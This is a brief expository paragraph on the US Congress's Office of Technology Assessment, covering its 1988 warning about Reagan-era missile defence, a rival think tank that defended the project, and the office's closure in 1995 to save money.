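Congress once had its own expert staff in the Office of Technology Assessment, which began work in 1974. In 1988 the office warned that the Reagan administration's planned missile defence might fail catastrophically in its first real battle. Seitz, Jastrow and Nierenberg had founded a think tank to defend the same project. In 1995 a new majority in Congress closed the office to save about $20 million a year, which left members more dependent on outside experts and their funders.
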